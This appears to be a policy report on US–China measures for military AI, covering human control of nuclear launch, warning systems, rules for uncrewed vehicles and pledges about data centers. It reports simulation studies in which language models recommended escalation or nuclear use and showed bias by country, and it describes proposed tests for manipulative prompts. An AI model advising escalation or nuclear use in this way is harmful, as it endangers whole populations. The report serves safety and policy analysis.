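Independent information is easier to arrange, and it can make a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that during a tense week the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000. A warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks but also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of quiet days. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 9 percent, because quiet days are so much more common. If a second, equally accurate system with its own sensors and software also sounds an alarm, the chance rises to about 91 percent. But if the second system only repeats the first one's output, the chance stays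 at about 9 percent.

In the crisis model described earlier, a leader strikes after estimating the chance of attack at above 60 percent. Mistaking a repeated alarm for an independent one could therefore start a war. AI makes this mistake easier to make, since one model can feed several displays and word each summary differently.

**What "major" means.** Bessent's account rests on this word, and each obvious way of defining it leaves something out.

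| Test for "major" | Would include | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Type of weapon | A ballistic missile strike | A cyberattack that blacks out a city |
| Expected deaths | The bombing of a crowded base | An attack that blinds a warning satellite and kills nobody |
| Rank of the approving officer | Whatever a government reserves for senior commanders | Whatever it delegates to junior ones |
| Target | An attack on the other country's territory, nuclear forces or warning systems | A large battle far from any listed target |

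A list of targets looks best, because the victim can usually tell what was hit. The list would cover a small attack on a radar station that could look like the opening of a nuclear war. It could also include crewed warships and aircraft. Uncrewed vehicles that approach submarines or missile sites without attacking them need separate rules.

Put together, these choices might produce a text like this one (an illustration, which no government has proposed):

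> 1. Neither government will use a nuclear weapon unless an authorized person has approved that particular use.
> 2. Silence, lost communications or an expired deadline never count as approval.
> 3. The person who approves will have at least one source of warning independent of the AI system that raised the alarm.
> 4. If leaders die or lose contact, their authority will pass only to other people.
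> 5. No AI system will decide to begin an attack on the other country's territory, nuclear forces or warning systems.

The third point would probably be the hardest to negotiate, because each government would have to make a commitment about how its warning system works, though without disclosing any details.

### Proposals for going further

Before the Beijing summit in May, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler wrote for CNAS that Trump should reaffirm the nuclear pledge and then have working-level experts settle what it means in practice. They also wanted talks on conventional weapons, covering incidents such as an AI system launching a cyberattack against the wrong target or a collision between drone ships from the two countries. Washington could start from the principles in a 2023 framework on military AI that 54 other countries support. Stokes and Remler think the two presidents could refresh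 those principles and have their militaries fill in the details.

Stokes and Remler chose to focus on military AI because they consider it easier than the alternatives. Both governments want to avoid an accidental war, whereas talks about AI misuse soon raise Chinese surveillance of dissidents and distrust over the origins of COVID-19. But American forces have used AI in their campaigns against Venezuela and Iran, and Stokes and Remler consider this an advantage over China's military, whose AI is untested. Chinese officials may wonder why they should accept American principles on a subject where Americans claim to be ahead.

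Sun, who would put off detailed military talks, doubts that either country will soon open its nuclear systems to the other. But he wants the Lima principle made more specific. He suggests breaking nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps, from deployment to decision, and identifying the risk at each step. The two sides could then look for red lines that both accept.

Sun rejects a complete ban on AI in NC3 partly because AI may bring benefits. A ban would also require Washington to remove working AI systems from early warning, and both sides would first have to agree on which old software counts as AI. Red lines avoid most of this problem because a rule that no AI system may issue a launch order applies to a simple program as much as to an advanced one.

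Chinese experts are also willing to discuss the issues that the Lima statement leaves open. In *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, guests with experience of Track II talks discussed the risks of putting AI into early warning and command systems. Their discussion suggests that warning and decision support would be suitable subjects for the next unofficial meetings, though it falls far short of official agreement.

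The Federation of American Scientists recommends steps that each government could take alone. Each would keep AI out of the most sensitive components, such as launch authority, and build human control into technical requirements and training. The federation also wants officials to compare AI with other ways of getting the same result. For example, supporters of AI in nuclear command often say that it would give leaders more time, but a change of doctrine could do that too. A government that plans to fire only after an attack has landed does not need to decide within minutes. Some participants feared that AI would shorten the time, because fast analysis encourages fast decisions.

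*The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, a CSIS paper by Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, proposes that every AI system used to support nuclear, military or crisis decisions go through specialized tests before deployment. The tests would check whether a system is biased toward escalation, treats countries differently, invents facts or is vulnerable to manipulative prompts, and whether it leaves real choices to people. Neither country would have to share model weights, source code or classified data.

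They base their case on experiments that put language models in imaginary crises. Qwen2, a Chinese model, chose the escalatory option almost 45 percent of the time, and the American models Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory. In a later study of nuclear decisions, the Chinese model DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 percent of the time.

These percentages are weak evidence about current systems because Qwen2, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since. A high score is also not always a fault, since a country under attack may have good reason to escalate. It is hard to judge what score would be appropriate without results from human officials in the same scenarios.

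Some of the models tested were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain or France than when advising Russia or China. A Chinese officer who used such a model to predict American behavior might overestimate American aggression, and an ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the bias.

The tests should include the people as well. The specialists at the FAS workshop discussed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output despite visible reasons to doubt it. A military could measure this by inserting false alarms into exercises and counting how often officers overrule the software. If they almost never do, human approval is a formality. Each government could tell the other that it runs such exercises but keep the results secret.

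### Is the pledge empty?

Skeptics can say that the Lima pledge required no concession, since neither government meant to give a machine authority to launch nuclear weapons, and that nobody can verify it.

The second point is largely right, because the pledge is hard to check. An inspector who saw a console with a button for human approval would not know what software might be installed the following week, and in practice neither government would let an inspector into the room. The wider version of the pledge is even harder to check, because satellites cannot detect an adviser's influence on a president.

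In the early 1980s, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate if the country's leaders were dead. They settled on Perimeter, which left the last step to officers in a bunker. In 2019, two American defense scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that shrinking warning times might require the United States to build an automated response system. Neither the United States nor China is known to be planning one now. But the time pressure that made the idea attractive remains, so it is useful to have ruled out such systems while doing so is easy.

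Defenders of the pledge also say it sets a baseline. All of the five main nuclear powers except Russia have now made political statements of this kind. If Bessent's account is right, the idea also outlasted the administration that negotiated it, unlike many of Biden's agreements.

A baseline can constrain later planners too. An officer who wants to automate part of the launch process has to ask a president to break a public promise. That barrier would be weak in wartime or in a secret program. It is stronger while engineers are still writing specifications, and the FAS workshop found that modernization of American NC3 was at an early stage. A requirement for independent warning data is much easier to include at that point than to add later.

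CNAS gives the most weight to the reply that the pledge opens the way to working-level talks, but the record of such talks is poor. US and Chinese officials last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China declined to follow up, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. The Lima statement, made a year after that meeting, did not restart the talks.

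The three-way dialogue announced in Shenzhen may offer another chance. Just before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) argued that a commitment by the leaders would be significant if it came with clear instructions to start talks among experts. The declaration contains the commitment but not the instructions. The dialogue would include Russia, the one major nuclear power that has not made the pledge, so human control would be a natural early topic, but Russia's presence could also tie the subject to the war in Ukraine.

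### Effects on crises and on the arms race

A pledge of human control might ease a government's fear that its rival has connected its missiles to its warning system, so that a false alarm could launch them. Participants in the FAS workshop worried that governments would assume the worst about each other in this way. A leader with that fear has a reason to strike early in a crisis. But a promise without evidence would reduce the fear very little, for the same reason that an unsupported message about a stray drone would provide little reassurance.

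Most of the benefit of promising human control comes from keeping the promise. If a Chinese officer with a separate radar feed catches nine out of ten false alarms, Americans are safer whether or not they believe the officer exists, and an American officer who does the same makes Chinese people safer. Crisis stability therefore depends more on independent warning and on officers who have practiced questioning alarms than on how the promise about launch orders is worded. Each government has reason to provide both safeguards even if it suspects the other of cheating.

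An approval rule also creates a risk in a crisis, because if only a few people can authorize retaliation, an attacker may hope to prevent it by killing them or cutting their communications. The fourth point of the sample text therefore lets authority pass to other people. Each side would need to believe that the other's chain of command could survive, without knowing where everyone in it was.

The nuclear pledge does little to slow the arms race. A country with missile submarines that can survive an attack gains almost nothing from firing a few minutes sooner, so it has little reason to race. The conventional half of the Shenzhen understanding is harder to keep, because in a battle between drones, the side that waits for human approval may lose, and each military has reason to suspect that the other will stop waiting. The other side might discover a violation only after the fighting had started,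 far too late to meet the race model's condition for restraint. A pledge covering all major military operations would therefore probably fail. One limited to attacks that neither government would want to start by accident, such as a strike on the other's nuclear forces, has a better chance, because a violator would gain less and risk more.

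## Rules for autonomous military systems

An uncrewed vehicle can threaten a nuclear force by following a missile submarine and reporting its position, which makes an attack possible. A pledge about who decides to fire wouldn't prevent this. The vehicle might also collide with a warship, or a rival's crew might haul it out of the water. Rules for these vehicles therefore need to keep them from endangering nuclear forces and govern how they behave around other ships and aircraft. Some of the vehicles have a remote pilot and others are directed by software, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

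### Finding hidden missiles

Nuclear powers hide some of their missiles in submarines or on trucks, so that enough would survive a surprise attack to fire back. A country that fears losing this ability, called a second-strike capability, has a reason to fire first.

Navies have long used crewed submarines to trail each other's missile submarines, but they have too few to follow every one all year. Uncrewed vehicles could change this. In 2016 the United States launched Sea Hunter, an unarmed ship that can sail without a crew and was designed to trail quiet diesel submarines for months at a time.

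Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea, and its rival has a 10 percent chance of locating each one. If those chances are independent, the rival has a 1 in 10,000 chance of locating all four. If the chance for each submarine rises to 90 percent, the chance of locating all four rises to about two in three. But the chances may not be independent. If the rival tracks every submarine with the same software, one breakthrough could expose them all, so the owner might face a 10 percent risk to the whole force even when the chance for each submarine is only 10 percent.

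On land, the main problem in hunting mobile launchers is delay. A launcher driving at 50 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 7,900 square kilometers one hour after a satellite last detected it. After six minutes, the area is only about 79 square kilometers. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, which makes both areas smaller. The delay includes the weapon's flight time, so an armed drone already overhead is especially dangerous.

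In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, political scientist Michael Horowitz describes how AI could make nuclear forces easier to track. Drones could watch mobile launchers continuously, sensors in narrow seas could report passing submarines, and algorithms could combine the data fast enough to follow targets almost in real time. Horowitz argues that states less confident in their second-strike capability are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. For example, a government that thinks its submarines are exposed might plan to launch on warning. Tracking a rival's submarines could therefore undermine the rival's commitment to human control.

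Governments may fear that underwater drones can track their submarines far more than the technology justifies. Seawater blocks radar and most radio signals, so a drone that finds a submarine has trouble reporting it, and a nuclear submarine can easily outrun a small glider. But a government has to plan for what its rival might achieve in secret, and even a single drone outside a submarine base could worry it.

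### Limits near nuclear forces

According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a limit is more feasible if countries understand what it forbids, can comply with it and can verify that others comply, and if only a few countries need to take part for it to work. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed two limits relevant to nuclear forces: areas closed to autonomous systems, and a ban on nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) recommended versions of both for the Indo-Pacific.

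No government is known to have proposed a ban on autonomous strikes against nuclear forces. The closest thing to one is the Shenzhen understanding, which by Bessent's account concerns major military actions in general.

| Limit | What navies would do | What air and missile forces would do | What the other side could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-out areas | Keep uncrewed vehicles out of agreed waters | Keep drones out of the airspace above them | Most surface vessels and aircraft; few underwater vehicles |
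| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms | Keep crews on nuclear-armed submarines | Keep crews on nuclear bombers and mobile launchers | The platform, but not what it carries |
| No autonomous strike on nuclear forces | Have a person approve each attack on a missile submarine | Have a person approve each attack on a nuclear launcher | Almost nothing |

**Keep-out areas.** Horowitz and Scharre envisioned keep-out areas covering disputed territory, demilitarized zones and airline routes, to prevent unplanned clashes. The 2024 report proposes defining exclusion zones for armed uncrewed systems. Neither proposal quite fits the problem of submarine tracking, because unarmed vehicles can do the tracking. A zone that protects submarines would have to exclude sensors too.

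A zone would also benefit China's navy more than the US Navy. Chinese missile submarines sail from Hainan Island into the South China Sea, where a zone could cover much of their route, while American ones leave Washington State and Georgia for the open ocean. The United States might also fear that a zone would strengthen China's territorial claims. In 1986 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed barring anti-submarine activity from parts of the Pacific. This would likewise have favored the Soviet Union, whose submarines stayed close to home, and the United States did not take up the idea.

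Small drone-free zones around named bases on both sides would be easier to negotiate. They would reveal no secrets, since satellites constantly photograph the bases, whereas a zone around a patrol area would show the rival where to search. But a drone could still wait at the edge of a zone for a submarine to come out. Underwater violations would mostly be discovered by luck, as in December 2020, when an Indonesian fisherman caught an underwater glider that looked Chinese.

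**Nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms.** A ban would cover uncrewed vehicles that return to base, such as bombers and submarines, but not missiles or torpedoes. Keeping a crew aboard means someone can physically stop a launch if the software fails or a hacker takes over. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre knew of no country that had put nuclear weapons on such vehicles, so the ban would require no country to give up a working weapon. It probably wouldn't cover Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that Russia is developing, because Poseidon works more like a torpedo.

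Some governments may want to keep the option of putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, because a submarine that could hide for years might strengthen a second-strike capability. Checking whether these vehicles carry nuclear weapons would also become difficult once they were common. China paraded very large underwater drones in Beijing in September 2025, and a satellite photograph of one at its pier would not show what is inside.

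The main difficulty in banning autonomous strikes on nuclear forces is defining which strikes count. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so a drone that hunts DF-26 launchers is hunting nuclear forces even if its programmers didn't intend that. A mine that fires a torpedo at any passing submarine could hit one carrying nuclear missiles. An effective ban would have to cover autonomous attacks on all submarines and all dual-use launchers, and both militaries would lose weapons they want for a conventional war. CNAS's 2024 report points out that autonomy is mostly a matter of software, so an autonomous weapon looks much like a remotely piloted one. Even inspecting the wreckage might not show whether a person had approved the attack.

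A rule against following missile submarines would address the danger more directly, but a government whose submarines were followed might be unwilling to enforce it. Complaining about a particular drone would confirm that the drone had found a missile submarine and reveal how well the submarine's crew could hear. Navies also value their freedom to trail each other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on naval incidents that required warnings when submarines were exercising near other ships, but a summary from FAS lists no ban on following submarines.

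### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement is still the main model for rules about encounters. During the 1960s, Soviet and American crews buzzed and bumped each other and staged mock attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the American carrier *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. According to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs from the two countries later negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. Their governments signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

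Ships had to stay well clear of each other, keep out of each other's formations and use agreed signals when maneuvering nearby. Neither side could simulate attacks, shine lights at the other's bridge or perform aerobatics over its ships. According to the FAS summary, each side also normally gave three to five days' notice of anything dangerous to ships or aircraft, and reported incidents through its naval attaché in the other capital. Delegations met every year to review what had gone wrong.

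Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the US–Soviet agreement. He took the figures from an article by a retired admiral, who may have counted differently from the Soviet side, and relations were improving anyway. But the agreement also worked well when relations were bad. During the 1973 Yom Kippur War, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. In 1985, after several tense years, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

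The annual review may have mattered as much as the rules. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of eight violations around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that the head of the navy considered postponing the May review. A Pentagon lawyer replied that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish social program. Lehman later said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, it stopped. The Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

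Soviet naval officers had their own reason to protect the agreement. Captain Edward Melanson, a member of the American delegation, recalled in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) that they valued dealing directly with the US Navy because it set them apart from the other Soviet services. But the agreement could not stop harassment that Moscow ordered. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail through Soviet territorial waters.

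### The US–China agreements

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 set up regular meetings between the American and Chinese militaries about safety at sea, but no detailed rules of conduct. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American plane's 24 crew members for eleven days. Griffiths (2010) writes in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* that the agreement seems to have done nothing to prevent or resolve the incident. The two militaries discussed the collision at a special meeting in Guam five months later.

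Pedrozo, who worked on the 1998 negotiations, argued against copying the US–Soviet agreement, partly because it would flatter a Chinese navy that then had no aircraft carriers. China now has three, which weakens that objection, but his other main objections are still strong. Washington and Beijing disagree about whether foreign militaries may collect intelligence in a country's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Much of the harassment of US ships came from vessels outside China's navy. In March 2009, two cargo ships working with Chinese government vessels tried to snag the sonar cable of the USNS *Impeccable* and then stopped in its path.

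In November 2014 the two defense ministries agreed on rules of behavior for encounters between their ships, and in 2015 they added an annex on aircraft. Much of the content resembles the US–Soviet rules. The air annex discourages aircrews from making unfriendly gestures.

The rules have not had a steady effect. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The number dropped after Biden and Xi met that November. The rules had not changed, so the drop probably reflected a decision in Beijing.

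The meetings have been less dependable than the Soviet ones. China did not attend a session in December 2020 after a dispute over the agenda, and it canceled the talks after Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. China treated the forum as a favor it could withdraw, whereas the Americans decided in 1980 to use their forum with the Soviets to raise complaints.

The working-level talks have continued when other contacts failed. China's defense minister declined to meet his American counterpart in November 2024 (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*), but the maritime group still held its annual session that month. In 2026 it met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Shanghai session opened two days after Washington announced new chip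 restrictions. This is encouraging, but a chip dispute is a much easier test than a crisis over Taiwan.

### When nobody is aboard

On 15 December 2016 the USNS *Bowditch*, an American survey ship, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese navy ship launched a small boat, whose crew took one of the gliders. According to the Pentagon, the Americans asked for it back by radio, and the Chinese ship's crew acknowledged the calls but left. The Pentagon said the glider was collecting unclassified data on the ocean and had sovereign immunity. China's Defense Ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships. China returned the glider five days later.

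The two crews could talk to each other and no ships collided, which is much of what the 2014 rules were meant to ensure. But those rules were written for military ships and aircraft. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship has a commanding officer and a crew under military discipline, and a glider's lack of both made it possible to treat it as lost equipment.

A clearer rule might not have prevented the seizure, because Beijing may have wanted to show its displeasure that President-elect Trump had taken a phone call from Taiwan's president less than two weeks earlier. But the rule would have made it harder for Beijing to use the excuse that the device was unidentified.

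Several other rules also assume that someone is aboard. The last column below shows how drafters could adapt them.

| Current practice | Why it depends on a crew | Version for uncrewed vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Ships signal their intentions by radio, flag or light | Nobody aboard can read a signal or answer a question | An automatic broadcast of identity and course, and a radio frequency that reaches the operator |
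| Ships don't shine lights at each other's bridges | There may be no bridge and nobody to dazzle | No jamming or blinding of sensors and control links |
| Commanders use caution when they approach | Software may miss an unusual warning that a sailor would understand | Fixed minimum distances |
| No rule forbids seizure, because boarding a crewed warship could start a war | Taking a drone endangers nobody | No seizing, towing or damaging; return of lost vehicles within a set time |

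A pilot who would hesitate to hit a crewed aircraft may take more risks with a drone. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone it was harassing over the Black Sea, and the Reaper went down. But a drone's owner also has less reason to retaliate. When Iran shot down a large American drone in June 2019, Trump called off a strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate. Uncrewed vehicles may therefore cause more incidents but make each one less dangerous, unless a vehicle damages a crewed ship or comes close to nuclear forces.

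Drones also need a way to signal that their operators have lost control. CNAS's 2024 report recommends creating such a signal. Ships already have a similar one, showing two red lights at night when they cannot maneuver. But a rival could use the signal to identify drones that are easy to steal, so navies would have little reason to use it without a rule against seizure. A navy might also fake a loss of control to explain a drone near a submarine base, so a drone that uses the signal should always have to leave once its operator regains control.

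### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in 2021. It would set rules for autonomous vehicles, especially at sea and in the air. Militaries could also share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult afterwards about anything puzzling, perhaps over a hotline. Governments would need to write the agreement down so that everyone knew what to expect, but it would not have to be legally binding.

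Autonomous vehicles have been compared with the warships and privateers of earlier centuries, which spent months beyond their governments' reach. Prize law, which European states developed over several hundred years, specified which ships these crews could attack, how ships had to identify themselves and what happened to captured cargo and sailors. Governments could not supervise each captain, so they agreed on rules in advance.

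A strong argument for rules about conduct is that they are much easier to verify than limits on how autonomous a system may be. Anyone nearby can see whether a drone keeps its distance, but checking how autonomous it is would require access to a rival's code.

One approach is to look for rules that a government would hurt itself by breaking. For example, each side could announce that its armed drones will fire only if fired on. If both do so, neither gains by shooting first. This requires software to recognize an attack correctly. If it mistakes a sensor fault or a collision for gunfire, drones on both sides may fire, each registering its shot as return fire. Near crewed ships, it would be safer to require a person's approval even for return fire and accept the loss of some drones.

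Horowitz and Scharre also consider marking vehicles with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. They warn that a military might lie and that "levels of autonomy" are hard to define, especially if a vehicle can switch between modes. Even operators have misunderstood their own automated systems. Markings that identified the owner and gave a way to reach the operator would be more useful, because the crew of a nearby ship could test them by calling the operator.

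Rules can collapse when militaries gain by breaking them. Submarines in the First World War could not follow prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and governments soon abandoned the restraints. Similarly, no navy would let its drones broadcast their positions during a war, so an autonomous incidents agreement would apply in peacetime and crises.

### What has followed

The idea has gained supporters slowly. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organization, gave CNAS $100,000 to study the idea's feasibility. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* quotes a participant's guess that a one-day workshop had involved more hours of thought about such measures than all previous work combined. Kahn's *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023) argued that governments should act while military AI was still taking shape. In China, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel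 in the People's Liberation Army, cited the 1972 agreement in 2020 when he called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI.

CNAS's 2024 report offers Washington and Beijing a more practical version of the proposal. It recommends amending their existing agreements to cover uncrewed vehicles, because the two militaries have already accepted the norms behind those agreements. If China refuses, the United States could adopt the rules alone. Godek and Elmgren also propose adapting existing military channels, including the maritime talks and the Defense Telephone Link, to handle AI incidents in the physical world.

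The two governments have so far worked on communication in general. In September 2026 they pledged to speed up work on military crisis communications and sign a memorandum, ABC News reported. Officers and officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The American side said they discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), emphasized avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither account mentioned uncrewed vehicles.

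According to the Russian magazine *Profile*, the *South China Morning Post* reported in mid-November that disagreements within the US administration were slowing talks on the memorandum. No public report up to 5 December shows that the two sides have signed it.

The maritime talks may offer a quicker route. At the Shanghai session, the two militaries reviewed how they had carried out the 2014 rules and exchanged ideas for their 2027 working group, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). They could add uncrewed vehicles to the working group's agenda. The 2015 annex on aircraft shows that they can extend the rules without reopening the whole text. A new annex should also cover vehicles that coast guards, research institutes or fishing fleets operate for their governments. Otherwise either side could avoid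 the rules by assigning its vehicles to one of these operators.

### Crisis stability and the arms race

Restraint near nuclear forces mainly reduces how much a side would lose if it waited and was attacked. In the crisis model, that loss is 100. It might rise to 120 if the rival has been tracking the side's submarines, because fewer would survive. The threshold for striking first would then fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Keeping the trackers away would reverse this. It could also slow the arms race, since a government that doubts its submarines will survive has a reason to build more missiles.

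Cheating would be tempting and hard to detect, because a navy that secretly learned to follow every enemy submarine would gain an enormous advantage, and its rival might not find out for years. In the race model, competitors rarely hold back under these conditions. Each country should therefore rely mainly on quieter submarines, decoys and better concealment for its missiles. The ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed platforms would be easier to keep, because crewed platforms already fill that role. It would reduce the risk of an accidental launch but would not make submarines harder to find.

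Encounter rules mainly change how each side interprets the other's behavior. A captain who knows how a drone should behave, and can reach its operator, is less likely to mistake a fault for an attack. This helps in the minutes when a local commander has to decide whether to shoot. Breaking the rules brings little advantage, and the other crew can often film the violation.

These rules would do almost nothing for arms-race stability. The 1972 US–Soviet agreement did not limit either fleet, and the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, which offers a Chinese perspective, argues that the agreement changed the form of the rivalry without easing the tension. Rules for drones might even encourage both navies to deploy more of them by making accidents less serious. But the rules could still help keep a mechanical failure, such as a faulty rudder, from starting a war, even if the navies remain rivals.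 Encounter rules are the better place to start because the two militaries already have a text they can amend and a meeting where they can do it.

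## Pledging not to attack data centers

Governments could protect large data centers by promising not to attack them. Unlike missile submarines and mobile launchers, which survive by hiding, a large data center can't be concealed, because it fills a site the size of a town, draws as much power as a city and gives off heat that satellites can detect. No government is known to have proposed a no-attack pledge between the United States and China, and one well-known theory of AI deterrence depends on leaving the sites exposed.

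### Why anyone would strike one

Data centers hold the chips that train and run advanced AI, and armed forces increasingly need these facilities. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general quoted by Fortune (2026), calls data "a strategic asset" because long-range missiles, aircraft, satellites and drones depend on shared data to work together.

The sites are also growing. Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, lists an 11-gigawatt site in Texas, a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana and a proposed campus in Utah with its own gas pipeline. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. With so much value in a few fixed places, an attacker can destroy a lot with a few shots, which is also the problem with putting ten warheads on a missile in a silo.

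Some American strategists discuss such attacks openly. In May, Jacob Stokes called for talks with China on military AI. His later *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by CNAS, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that his options include military strikes on Chinese data centers. Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

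Despite that caution, a commentary on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 objected that technological competition was no reason for war. It also quoted William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who warned that such a strike could start a war between two nuclear powers. CNAS does not speak for the US government, but a Chinese planner who reads about such an exercise may wonder whether the Pentagon is rehearsing similar strikes.

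### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They start from the fear that a country with sole control of superintelligence could quickly invent weapons that nobody else could resist, and perhaps neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. In their theory, rivals would sabotage the project before it got that far, first by quietly interfering with training, then by launching open cyberattacks, and finally by bombing the data centers. If every country expects this response, none will make a serious bid for dominance.

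The three want governments to make this threat more stable by agreeing on a series of escalating responses and by letting each other see enough to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They also want data centers built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Heavily protecting data centers is a problem for the theory, because a rival might think the country doing so is preparing to seek dominance.

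The clearest trigger would be "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would give rivals a chance to act. They also report David Abecassis's objection that the process might take only days or weeks.

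Critics have attacked nearly every step:

- **The threat may be empty.** Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.
- **A racer may have little to lose.** Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that stopping a project costs a country about as much as having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push a racer towards safer methods and make it spend money on protection.
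- **There may be no decisive lead to prevent.** Peter Wildeford, who made the case against the theory in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and Oscar Delaney note that the two countries are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion could turn a short lead into an enormous one.
- **Governments may misread what they see.** Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines American analysts who notice China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a superintelligence project. They could also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms, since the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing power than its American rivals.

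Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself, and that clear threats and more openness would reduce them. This is a fair answer to part of Arnold's argument, since governments will spy on each other's AI projects with or without a theory of deterrence.

### The strikes in the Gulf

Attacks on data centers stopped being hypothetical on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. Iran responded with strikes on neighboring countries. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, its Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, causing fires and power cuts, and the firefighting did further damage. A drone also damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, though it may have been aimed at something nearby.

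People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food delivery apps, and the data centers there were still not working normally ten days later. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a list of targets that named dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies (Balents, 2026, *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*). The United States may also have attacked data centers in the region. In April, The Washington Times (2026) reported that, according to analysts, both it and Iran had done so.

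A cheap drone can therefore shut down an expensive data center, at least for a while. But the Gulf sites were within easy range of Iran, while most American and Chinese data centers are an ocean away from the other country's forces. If either country fired a conventional missile across that ocean, officers watching the launch could not tell whether it carried a nuclear warhead, a danger that Iran's drones did not create.

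### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict, which governs conduct during war, classifies every object as either civilian or a military objective. Just Security explains that a data center becomes a military objective only if its present or intended use contributes effectively to military action and damaging it would give the attacker a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A center that processes intelligence or runs military AI would usually meet both conditions, while one that only stores park rangers' personnel records would not.

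A data center is a lawful target only if that particular building serves the military, so a contract between its owner and an army isn't enough. Amazon shares a large Pentagon cloud contract with three other companies, but no public evidence shows that American forces used the Gulf sites. American rules generally keep the Pentagon's data inside the United States or on its bases. Iranian state television said the aim of attacking the sites was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting Iran's enemies. An attack for that purpose would be unlawful, since an attacker has to establish a target's role before firing and presume that a site is civilian if in doubt.

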